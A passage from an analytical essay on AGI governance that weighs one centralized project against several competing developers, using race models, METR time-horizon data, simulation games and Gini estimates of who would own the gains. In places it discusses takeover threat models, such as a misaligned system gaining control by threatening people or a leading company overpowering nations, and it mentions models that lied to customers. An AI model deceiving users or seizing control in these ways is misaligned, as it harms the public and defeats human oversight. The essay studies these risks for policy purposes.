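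A merged project could even be easier to infiltrate. One author gave the example of the government replacing three laboratories of 100 employees each with a single project of 1,000, which would give a foreign intelligence service over three times as many people to bribe or deceive. The same author expected that the government could strongly protect between two and five projects.

A critic answered with invented numbers. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of success against a single project. Against three projects, the thief has to divide the effort, so the chance against each falls to 33%. The chance of stealing from at least one, however, rises to 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. This assumes that the three attempts are independent and that any of the three models is worth stealing. Supporters of competition cannot easily reject the second assumption, because if the companies are close enough in capability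 to check one another, a thief needs only the weights of the least secure one.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the overall effect is unclear. They think merging is more likely to keep model weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive. Theft would end a developer's monopoly, but it would give the model to people whom no regulator or shareholder could restrain.

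Overall, they think merging is "probably net bad" because of the risks from concentrated power, though they hold this view loosely and call the piece a rough research note. They think regulation can contain much of the harm from racing between Western companies, and they put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who put that chance at 50% could accept everything they say about power and still want a single project. They also think that good and bad versions of each arrangement differ more than the arrangements themselves do. A fair comparison therefore has to assume the same quality of government in both cases. A government too weak to regulate five companies would probably also be too weak to run or restrain one very powerful project.

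### More developers, more gambles

In the most developed reply to the note, a reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems and some are misaligned, and each additional developer makes another draw. If every draw carried an independent 5% risk of disaster, the total risk would be 5% with one developer and 23% with five. Racing may raise the risk of each draw, but the total would grow with the number of developers even if none of them raced.

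The argument assumes that attack is easier than defence. The critic expected a misaligned system to beat an aligned one with similar resources, because people are fragile and threatening a few of them might be enough to gain control. The aligned system would then help little, even if its makers had finished it three months earlier. The defences the critic trusted, such as control over who may use the largest computers, were themselves forms of centralisation.

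One author replied that a single responsible developer might save the situation. It could find and share a way to align advanced AI. It could produce convincing experiments showing that ordinary training leads AI systems to seek power, which would change how every company and regulator behaved. Or it could show that safe development was commercially viable, leaving the others without an excuse. The critic put the chances that these achievements would make a meaningful difference, if they happened, at 75%, 30% and 20% respectively, and doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors.

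To illustrate their disagreement, suppose each project has a 40% chance of solving alignment. If a single success is enough, five independent projects are much better than one, because the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If a single failure is fatal, five are much worse, because all five must succeed and the chance of that is 0.4⁵, or 1%.

In practice the projects would not be independent. Companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods, so their projects would often succeed or fail together. If all five always did, the chance would be 40% on either assumption, regardless of the number of projects. This dependence weakens both the urn argument and the authors' hope.

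The author who replied thought that one good developer could outweigh the bad ones now and for the next few years, but that this might reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. This implies that the best number of developers may fall as AI improves. In a later exchange, the critic pointed out that customers had kept using highly capable models that lied to them, which suggested that the market might not reward aligned AI. The author agreed, had also become more worried about racing, and now thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

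They also disagreed about whether strict regulation would amount to centralisation. The critic thought it would, because rules strict enough to work would put one authority in charge of who may train which models. The author objected that an authority that can refuse permission is very different from a project with sole control of the technology. On concentration of power, the author's argument is more convincing. A regulator that can only refuse permission cannot use a model to take over a country, although it might favour one company until the others disappear.

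### Whether several developers would stay level

All of this assumes that several developers would remain close enough to restrain one another. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR gives a reason to doubt this. Her argument starts from the growing need for AI to defend against AI. Software companies already need it to find the security flaws that other people's AI can discover, and auditors, police forces and armies may come to depend on it in the same way.

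The top companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in capability, so one developer could become dominant even in a country that started with several. Cotra fears that the leader's AI could become so powerful that no other system could defend against it. Governments would then rely on that company for protection. Or the company could sell nothing and use its AI to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

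METR's measurements allow a rough conversion of a developer's lead in months into a lead in capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's older estimate, cited in *METR Time Horizons*, was that this horizon doubled every seven months. The latest figure, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is about 3.6 months. If the horizon doubles every D months, a developer that is L months ahead of a rival on the same path has a horizon 2^(L/D) times as long. For a six-month lead, this is 2^(6/7), or 1.8, at the old pace and 2^(6/3.6), or 3.2, at the new one.

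| Doubling time | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1.8 months (hypothetical) | 3.2 times | 10 times | 102 times |

The best public models can now do tasks of about 27 hours. A developer six months behind would manage tasks of about 8.5 hours at the current pace, or about 15 at the old pace. If the doubling time stays the same, a six-month lead will still multiply task length by 3.2 next year, as it does now. Cotra's argument holds only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, as it does down the rows of the table, or if the lead lengthens because the leader has better AI to do its research.

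There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

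In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), the co-author of Forethought's note, read this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. The evidence for the first link has become much stronger. The second is still in doubt, because researchers also need computers for their experiments, and extra labour achieves little if computing power runs short. A twofold speed-up rules out the most pessimistic views about this bottleneck, but the shortage could still come later. Davidson thinks an explosion "still could go either way", although full automation would make progress two to three times faster even without one. Twice the present pace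 would give a doubling time of 1.8 months, and a six-month lead would then amount to a factor of ten.

The factor of 3.2 follows reliably from the doubling time, but it is a less reliable measure of the gap between two companies. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Changing the 3.6-month doubling time by that much would make a six-month lead equal to a factor of between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. Early in 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The top of that range is twelve times the bottom, so METR could hardly have detected a six-month lead on those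 tasks.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon also do not always mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with task length, so time horizons are better suited to comparing today's leading models with each other than with models from a few years ago.

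Benchmarks also favour work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on work inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times those OpenAI observed and 41 times those Google observed. If the overstatement were the same for every developer, the ratio between their task lengths would not change. But Naam also finds that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predict, which would make a six-month lead a smaller advantage.

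Being able to do tasks 3.2 times as long does not make a company 3.2 times as powerful, even if task length is measured perfectly. The difference might hardly matter in accounting but be decisive in cyberwarfare, if it let one side find flaws that nobody else could repair. Power also depends on money, legal authority and how many copies of a model its owner can run. A rival may not stay on the same path as the leader, since it can steal the leader's weights, hire its staff or learn from its products. The calculation supports the claim that faster progress makes a given lead more valuable, but it does not show at what point a lead becomes dominance.

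Rising costs could reduce the number of developers even without an intelligence explosion. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this would leave only one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and both cover their costs, and antitrust law discourages monopolies. They worry more that one developer could pull far ahead, but think regulation could make this risk very low. Regulators could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also require it to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of its best one. Selling the weights would directly cap the leader's advantage, but it would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

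### Designs between one and many

A government could centralise the most dangerous stage of development and leave the rest to competition. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a single project that would only pre-train models and test their safety, while private companies adapted the models and sold access to them. A more detailed version, raised in the discussion of their note, would have more than five such companies. The project could do further training only when its safety tests or its own research required it. It could not sell to the public, lobby or spend its profits on shaping public opinion. No Western competitor would be pressing it to train larger models, and customers could still choose between suppliers.

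A law and a supervising agency would have to enforce these limits. If the companies could only use models on the project's computers, the project could cut them off, and few companies would dare to report abuses by their sole supplier. If they held the weights themselves, they could keep using their existing models after a dispute, but they would need the project again for the next generation. Either way, the project's staff would have the newest model before anyone else, along with AI agents able to do research. The design therefore deals well with monopoly prices and political lobbying, but the staff would still have the exclusive access on which the coup argument depends. Monitors from outside the project would have to watch how the staff used the models, and a government that wanted to misuse the project would have to be unable to dismiss those monitors.

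Cotra proposes requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, rather than changing the number of companies. If outsiders could buy the same AI that a company's own researchers use, the company could not secretly accumulate the superhuman workforce that makes a takeover plausible. Cotra thinks it would be hard to keep several companies at the same level, and that a tighter race would leave less time for safety.

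Such a rule would need a precise definition of internal use. A company has to run a new model to test it, so a six-month testing period could hide six months of private use. The company could also technically comply by charging a price that nobody would pay, or by selling a few copies while running a million of its own. Forethought's requirement of cheap access would help prevent the first, and a limit on the share of computing power that a company may reserve for itself would help prevent the second. Safety is a harder problem. If a model is too dangerous to sell, the company would have to stop using it, even for research on how to make it safe. An exemption for such research would be reasonable, but a company could easily use it to hide other work.

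Cotra also proposes that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train in a different loyalty. This would protect better against a plot inside a company than against one inside a government that can change the law. One reader of the article thought an all-powerful company was a less likely danger than partial or full nationalisation, in which the executive branch would decide what values frontier AI should have.

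Both of Cotra's rules depend on a third party to verify compliance, and METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how such verification might work. METR obtained a high level of access, but Anthropic could redact any non-public material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them rested on redacted material. A regulator with legal powers could demand the same evidence and keep it confidential. That would be enough to enforce a rule, but the public would have to trust the regulator's findings. A single developer would have less reason for this secrecy because its only competitors would be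 foreign, but a government closely tied to it might prefer that no one examined it.

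## Models and simulations of development races

Each developer's risk of disaster is fixed in the urn comparison, but developers choose how careful to be, and that choice depends on what they expect their rivals to do. Game theorists study such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

### The 2016 race model

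In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

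Suppose every team knows all the capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The second team therefore lets the leader win as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is greater than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

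The average risk depends on how large the lead tends to be. If the n capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the lead has probability density n(1 − Δ)ⁿ⁻¹ and averages 1/(n + 1). Averaging the leader's risk over all possible leads gives, for two or more teams:

chance of disaster = 1 − [1 − (1 − e)ⁿ⁺¹] / [e(n + 1)]

This agrees with the formula Armstrong and colleagues give for capabilities between 0 and µ, with µ set to 1. The table shows the formula's results for two and five teams, along with results from their formulas for teams that know less.

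| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |

When capabilities are public, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face the same risk as two teams that regard each other's victory as a disaster. Extra teams raise the risk in this model by shrinking the leader's lead. They do not each add a separate chance of disaster, because only the winner's precautions count.

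These percentages are not forecasts and depend heavily on µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 5, two teams with public capabilities and an enmity of 0.5 would face a risk of about 10% instead of 42%.

Shared ownership would reduce the risk by lowering enmity (e). Suppose that two companies care only about profit, start with an enmity of 1, and each buy a third of the other. The winner then keeps two-thirds of its profit and the loser receives one-third. Losing without a disaster is now worth half as much as winning, so e is 0.5 and the risk falls from 67% to 42%. For five companies to reach the same enmity, each would need to own a sixth of every other company, keeping only a third of itself.

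This works only if the people who set the safety level benefit from a rival's success. Selling shares to the public, or to foreigners in the hope of calming rival states, would not lower e for managers who want to win for fame or control.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied another way of sharing the prize in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Companies promise to give a fraction τ of any extremely large profits to good causes. The promise multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw), where w measures how much less the companies value those causes than their own profits. If the winner gives away half its profits and the companies value the causes as much as those profits (w = 0), enmity halves. If w is 0.4, an enmity of 1 falls only to 0.625, and the risk with two teams falls from 67% to 49%.

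Bova and colleagues found that companies gain most from a windfall clause, a promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AGI, when the race is most dangerous. The clause could be written to take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company is bound alone. Enforcing it is harder, because a company with enormous profits from AGI might be able to obstruct the courts.

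A second, less expected result of the 2016 model is that information can increase the danger. The safest teams in the table are those that know nothing about anyone's capability. Such a team has to choose one level of safety for every situation, so it cannot cut safety sharply just when a rival is close. At an enmity of 0.5, however, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, so full information is not always the most dangerous case.

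Adding teams raises the risk in most versions of the model. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, more teams can make the race safer. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, the formula gives a 3.0% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

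### What a single developer would do

A single team in the 2016 model has no competitors, so it chooses complete safety and disaster is impossible. This result depends on the assumption that enough care removes all danger. If researchers did not know how to align a superintelligence, even a very patient monopolist could build a misaligned one. The model also leaves out other reasons to hurry, such as impatient investors.

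A monopolist may also be careless because other people bear most of the harm. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider a company that can release an AI product now or test it further. The company's interests match society's only if the harm to others divided by its own liability equals the benefit to consumers divided by its profit. Suppose an accident would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, while a safe release would earn the company $1 billion and benefit consumers by $3 billion. The first ratio is 9 and the second is 3, so the company would release the product too readily even without a competitor.

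A competitor can lead a company to release earlier or later. The first company to release gains customers, which can lead both to release early even when they would earn more in total by waiting. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because a company that expects both products to turn out safe has more to gain from being first. But each company can learn from the other's release, so each may wait for the other to take the risk. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, which is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but not for a superintelligence that has escaped control.

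Customers may also pay for safety, as Miles Brundage suggested in the *Superintelligence* reading group. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, a 2020 model, customers may discover that a developer ignored precautions and refuse its product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, extends the idea to a chain of sellers. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The agencies lose money when the model gives bad advice.

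Competition between the agencies generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. But the provider may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. A designated AGI company that sold to a competitive market would be in a similar position. In this model, minimum safety standards raise investment in safety, although very strict ones could reduce profits enough to drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the result does not apply to them, because customers cannot punish a supplier after a catastrophe that ends the market.

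### Two developers or many

Economists disagree about whether adding developers beyond the second further increases the danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that a single developer is the safest case, two competitors are the worst, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. In the model, each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but beyond an unknown threshold the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone. Because the threshold is the same for all developers, five developers at a given level of restriction are no more dangerous than one at that level.

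In equilibrium all developers choose the same restrictions, and the level depends on the developer that most wants to win. The pressure to loosen them is proportional to (N − 1)π / [N(N + π)], where N is the number of developers and π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe. If π is 0.1, the expression falls from 0.024 with two developers to 0.016 with five, because a slight advantage is less likely to decide a contest with more competitors. But if π is 10, it rises from 0.42 to 0.53. Polborn notes that the finding that more developers reduce the pressure depends on the prize being relatively small. Adding developers can therefore increase the pressure if the most reckless one cares far more about winning than about catastrophe.

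A year later, Polborn and two other economists reached a different conclusion with a different model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, when the same total is spread over more companies, more of it goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the home institution of two of the economists, extra resources may improve safety when there are few companies, because each can then spend on both speed and safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

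Both results come from equations, not from observations of AI companies. Comparing them is still useful because it identifies what would have to be learned by observing companies, such as whether a new one mainly takes chips and researchers from existing ones or brings in new resources.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between AI laboratories, using specific dates and percentages. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but slower progress gives safety researchers more time, and a catastrophe at one laboratory ruins all the laboratories.

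| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule on pace for all laboratories | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

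Gan assumes that the total danger at any given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories. The rise from 53% to 81% therefore comes entirely from faster racing.

The 75% figure is an input taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the input were 25%, a common rule would reduce the risk to about 4%. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%, and with an input below about 12%, no strength of competition makes the laboratories race at the assumed speed. The direction of the results is therefore more credible than the numbers, but someone who shares the typical researcher's estimate has less reason to accept either.

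The model is most useful for separating the pace of development from the number of developers. A racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is now the prize's share of the industry's total value. This threshold is about 0.083 with three laboratories (N = 3) and 0.0025, or r, with one. It is also r when several laboratories follow a common rule on pace, so a binding rule could make them as patient as a monopolist without putting the technology in one company's hands.

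Such patience might be hard to get from either. To bring the risk down to 6%, the laboratories would have to almost stop capability research and wait more than four years longer than in a race. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, which could overtake them in that time. Voluntary agreements about safety checks would not have the same effect. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Even if the accord led three laboratories to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would race faster in response, and the risk in Gan's model would fall only from 75% to 54%.

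### Whether danger restrains the racers

The teams in the 2016 model choose their safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances steadily, at a fraction g of the fastest possible pace of development. There is no risk of disaster while both companies' AI stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Once the more advanced company's AI exceeds that level, a disaster becomes possible, and it can become more likely the further the AI goes beyond it.

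If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Under pacing, a leader that is too far ahead of safety knowledge pauses, and companies that are level with each other advance in step with that knowledge. At intermediate danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. The two companies can therefore restrain themselves without a merger or government intervention, but only if the danger also threatens their profits.

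Pacing together is worth more to the companies than racing together when the effective hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the pace of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum pace, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If safety advances at half the maximum pace and simultaneous full-speed progress would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year, the threshold is a hazard of 5% a year. At 4%, both would earn more by racing, although most people outside the companies would surely consider that risk intolerable.

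*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that a worse catastrophe does nothing to discourage racing. A catastrophe would hurt every player, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when each player compares racing with holding back. Dziuda describes similar reasoning in the UChicago Harris account, where a company that would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway may as well take part and hope to win.

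These models differ in whether one player's restraint reduces the danger. Stopping may be in a player's own interest if its rival would slow down too or if each developer adds to the risk, but the player gains nothing by stopping if the rival will build the same system just as quickly and dangerously. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies this reasoning to two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. Whether pausing is in their interest depends on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about the technology.

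The value of information also changes when players can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their latest systems for a time, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is the opposite of the 2016 result that ignorance is safest. Real companies watch and respond to one another, so the newer model is the better guide on this point. It supports disclosing what companies have built internally.

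Gan finds that publishing all capability research immediately would slow a race as much as a common rule would, since no laboratory could get ahead. Scott Alexander argued in 2015 that publication would let the most careless developer set the pace. They reach different conclusions because Gan assumes that everyone on the shared frontier has the same safety knowledge and that no outsider can use the findings, whereas Alexander's example of a careless developer, Dr. Amoral, is such an outsider.

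In these models, a developer that acts responsibly on its own gets mixed results. In Gan's model, if one of the three laboratories slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring.

The economist Joshua Gans is more pessimistic in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, the *Management Science* model of a socially minded developer among profit-seeking rivals. An earlier working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, concluded that such a developer has "neither the incentive nor ability" to minimise the use of its rivals' unrestricted products. The published version instead finds that doing so would be prohibitively expensive.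 That makes it slightly more plausible that a government could succeed, since it can spend more than a group of donors, but Gans does not show that any budget would be enough.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances, because it offers a safer route to AGI and gives private companies a reason to be more careful before anyone has succeeded. The developer in Gans's model, by contrast, acts only after release, so a public project would have a better chance of helping if it started early and were a serious contender.

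### Games and experiments with people

Simulation games drop the mathematical models' assumption that developers calculate correctly, because the players are people who can panic, bluff and misunderstand one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total. Participants play governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet and Baidu, that are trying to develop radically transformative AI.

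The companies usually raced. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and the theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. As the race intensified, companies tended to join their home governments in national blocs, so a game that began with several companies could end as a contest between two states. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Cooperation usually required government intervention, through nationalisation in China or a public-private partnership in the United States.

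The evidence consists of three facilitators' recollections, which an independent interviewer collected systematically, and does not include how often each outcome occurred. The designers also built the game to resemble a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so players' decisions to race show little about how likely a race is. They did not compare games with one company to games with many. The sessions are better evidence of how a plan might go wrong, for instance by provoking an attack on the leader, than of how real executives would behave.

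An online experiment gives more precise results about a much simpler race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and every later round, so the average length was nine rounds.

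Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was proportional to the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The scoring may partly explain the first result. One unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to beat an opponent who always played safely, and it carried only a 10% risk of a setback even in the most dangerous group. When the maximum risk was 10%, two players who always played unsafely could expect about 61 points each, compared with about 59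 for two who always played safely.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns afterwards and found that people tended to copy a rival's unsafe choice. When the players were level and a participant had just played safely, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. The effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and it depended on the player's own previous move.

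The finding about copying is relevant to companies that watch one another closely, but in the experiment a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a misaligned superintelligence could harm everyone. Every race also had two players, so the results cannot show whether five would behave better or worse. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to larger groups, but with language models as the players. The models followed more extreme policies than people did, so a simulation that uses them in place of executives could miss much of the variety in how people respond to a race.

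## Calculations of who would own and benefit from AGI

The race models treat the prize for reaching AGI as a single number and leave out who would receive it. Bostrom, by contrast, compares a company whose shares anyone in the world can buy with a project owned by the US government, and concludes that the company would spread the gains more evenly.

### Worldwide shareholders or one nation's citizens

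Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American state project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership. Bostrom compares this with open global investment (OGI) using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything.

The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B, where B is the area under a curve showing how much of the total is held by the 10% of people with the smallest stakes, then the 20% with the smallest stakes, and so on. If all Americans have equal stakes in the state project and no one else has a stake, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of humanity and then climbs in a straight line to 100%. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so B is 0.021 and the Gini coefficient is 0.958, or about 0.96. Whenever a group shares something equally, the coefficient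 is the fraction of humanity outside the group.

For OGI, Bostrom starts from the Gini coefficient of world wealth, which Credit Suisse put at 0.889 in 2022. Share ownership is more concentrated than wealth, so he estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for it. This is lower than the state project's 0.96, even though that figure assumes perfect equality among Americans. The Insider, reporting UBS data, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.77 for wealth within the United States at the end of 2025. If Americans benefited from the state project in proportion to their wealth, its worldwide coefficient would be 1 − 0.042 × (1 − 0.77), or 0.99.

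More recent wealth figures roughly match Bostrom's. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) covers 56 markets with over 92% of the world's wealth. At the end of 2025, the 1.5% of adults with more than $1 million held 48.4% of the total. The next 15.3% held 38.8%, the 41.1% below them held 12.2%, and the 42.1% with less than $10,000 held 0.6%. These bands imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.82, and at most about 0.88 if nobody owes more than they own. However, the sample leaves out about 1.7 billion adults, mostly in poorer countries.

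The World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality* estimates that the richest 1% own 37% of the world's wealth and the poorest half own 2%, but nobody knows the precise figures. Bajard, Bauluz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Global wealth inequality on WID.world* that the Lab infers the distribution of wealth from income inequality for countries that together hold a quarter of household wealth, and they call their own estimates "unsatisfactory".

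Bostrom's step from wealth to shares is more doubtful. As evidence, he cites the richest 1% of Americans, who owned about 35% of the country's wealth but 54% of its listed shares. CBS News reports that they owned 31.7% of the wealth in the third quarter of 2025. According to FRED's Federal Reserve data series on corporate equities and mutual fund shares, the top 1% held $28.3 trillion of these assets, the next 9% held $20.9 trillion, and the bottom half of households held 1.1% of the total. Waya Media reports that the top 10% own just over 87% of the total, which puts the top 1% at about half.

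These figures imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.87 for share ownership among Americans, compared with 0.77 for their wealth. Including workplace pensions, which the Federal Reserve counts separately, would narrow this difference of 0.10, but it is far larger than the 0.01 to 0.03 that Bostrom allows for the world. The American coefficient for shares is about 40% closer to 1 than the coefficient for wealth. If the same is true worldwide, a wealth coefficient of 0.85 to 0.89 would imply 0.91 to 0.94 for shares. OGI would still have a lower coefficient than the idealised state project, but perhaps by only a few hundredths.

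A state project could make up that difference by sharing a small part of its gains with everyone on Earth. Paying out a fraction s of the gains in equal amounts multiplies the Gini coefficient by 1 − s, so an American project that paid out 5% would bring its coefficient down from 0.96 to 0.91. The measure also favours populous countries. China has about 17% of the world's people, so a Chinese state project with equal stakes for all its citizens would have a coefficient of 0.83, lower than OGI's, even though it would exclude every other country.

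### Votes and access to shares

Bostrom says his comparison covers "financial gains and influence", but the Gini coefficient for shares measures only the financial gains. In the earlier AGI Corp example, class A made up 90% of the shares, class B 9% and class C 1%, yet class C had about 85% of the votes. If a handful of founders held all the class C shares, and the remaining votes followed a distribution with a coefficient of 0.91, the coefficient for votes would be about 0.99. An American state project would at least give each adult citizen a vote for the politicians in charge of it, although Bostrom doubts that it would stay under effective democratic control.

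The comparison also assumes that people can buy shares if they want them. Even in the United States, only 58% of adults owned stock in April 2026, down from 62% a year earlier, according to Gallup figures reported in KBEW 98 Country's *How many Americans own stock?*. In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Retail Investing*, 55% of non-investors said they would be more likely to invest if they had a platform they trusted, but 76% had less than $50,000 to invest. Making brokerage accounts easier to open would help those who want a trusted platform more than people with no savings.

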